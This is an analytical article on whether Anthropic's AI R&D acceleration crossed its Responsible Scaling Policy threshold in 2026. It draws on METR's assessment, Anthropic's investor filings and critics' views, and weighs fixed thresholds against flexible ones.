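In August, Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

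METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Describing the result of 1.97 as "below 2" was a defensible guess about which side of the line it fell on, but a misleading description of the evidence, because 1.97 is effectively 2.

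### How fast was Anthropic accelerating?

METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published their findings on November 5, 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate wouldn't have surprised them.

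The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimate from this index depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's figures, and a commenter on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted the same graph differently:

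| Analysis | Rate compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a one-time jump and a steeper trend after it | 1.63 |

If we treat METR's interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is roughly 40%. This calculation overstates the precision of the data because, as Brinsa points out, the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty from the choice of which models to include. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later increase look larger.

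Anthropic's rule doesn't specify how sure the company must be that progress has doubled. If a company considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, the formula for weighing the two errors implies that it should treat the threshold as met once the probability reaches 20%. An estimate of 1.9 would then be more than enough, even though it is below 2.

Whether AI caused the acceleration is a separate question. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, with substantial uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, November 6, 2026).

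### A threshold met by expectation

In a filing made before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors on November 2 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, in a second amendment to the filing, it said it had determined that the threshold had been met. According to Zinner, who quotes the company, it based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

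One day before the second amendment, Anthropic wrote in Claude Mythos 5.2's system card (the document that reports a model's test results) that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. This is compatible with the filing, which is about the pace of research rather than one model.

A good argument supports deciding based on expectations. Benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear doubling in the scores will act late. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Deciding early also fits the cost formula, which uses the probability of harm rather than proof of it.

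The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw much more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers of the filing can therefore see which side of the threshold Anthropic chose, but not how close the decision was.

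Crossing the R&D threshold leads to further measures, though the policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The company plans ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic assessments of its models' alignment. An outside reviewer must also examine any significantly redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the threshold. It isn't obvious when this review becomes mandatory, because Anthropic based its determination on the pace of progress and not on any current model.

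### Do fixed lines help?

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy used thresholds more strictly. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, those versions tied each capability level to required safeguards and a commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a "binary trigger" and reports that the company replaced it with more flexible responses in February 2026.

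Anthropic's reason was that the overall risk depends on all developers, and if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development. It kept a conditional version of the old promise. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

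The argument for a fixed line is that it constrains the company that set it when stopping becomes expensive. A company that decides case by case can always find a reason why a model is fine. If the line and the test are public, outsiders can also notice when the company crosses the line. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the critic Mowshowitz wants companies to honor their thresholds even when they believe a particular crossing shouldn't count. But he expects that if a model crosses a line and seems harmless, the company will change the line or find another way around it.

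There is some support for this worry. The August report lists updated thresholds for automated R&D and novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. That doesn't show that Anthropic changed them to keep a model from crossing them, and a definition may need to change when researchers find a better measure. Still, a threshold that a company can revise between reports constrains the company less than the wording suggests. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, makes a similar point in defense of the new policy, noting that the company could always revise the old one.

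Fixed lines also encourage people to argue about small differences. Whether the factor was 1.97 or 2.03 in July made almost no difference to the danger, but it decided which label applied. A company can also report "not met" several times in a row while the quantity rises. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) traces estimates of Anthropic's acceleration from at least 1.5 in one system card to about 1.7 in another and about 1.9 in METR's assessment, all below 2. Part of the last increase came from including more unreleased models, so these figures aren't a clean trend.

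A company could fix much of this problem and keep its threshold by publishing the estimate and its uncertainty with the pass or fail decision. It could also add earlier thresholds with milder consequences, an option Anthropic mentions for automated R&D. If the limit on a behavior's rate is 5%, for example, the company might require extra monitoring from 3% and block the release at 5%. Each threshold would still have borderline cases, but a mistake at 3% would matter much less than a mistake at a single threshold that decides the release.

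A third verdict, "test more", would also help. With 200 trials and a limit of 5%, an evaluator could pass a model with at most four failures, reject one with sixteen or more, and run further trials on the rest. The models with true rates of 4% and 6% would each need more trials over 80% of the time, because 200 trials are too few to tell them apart.
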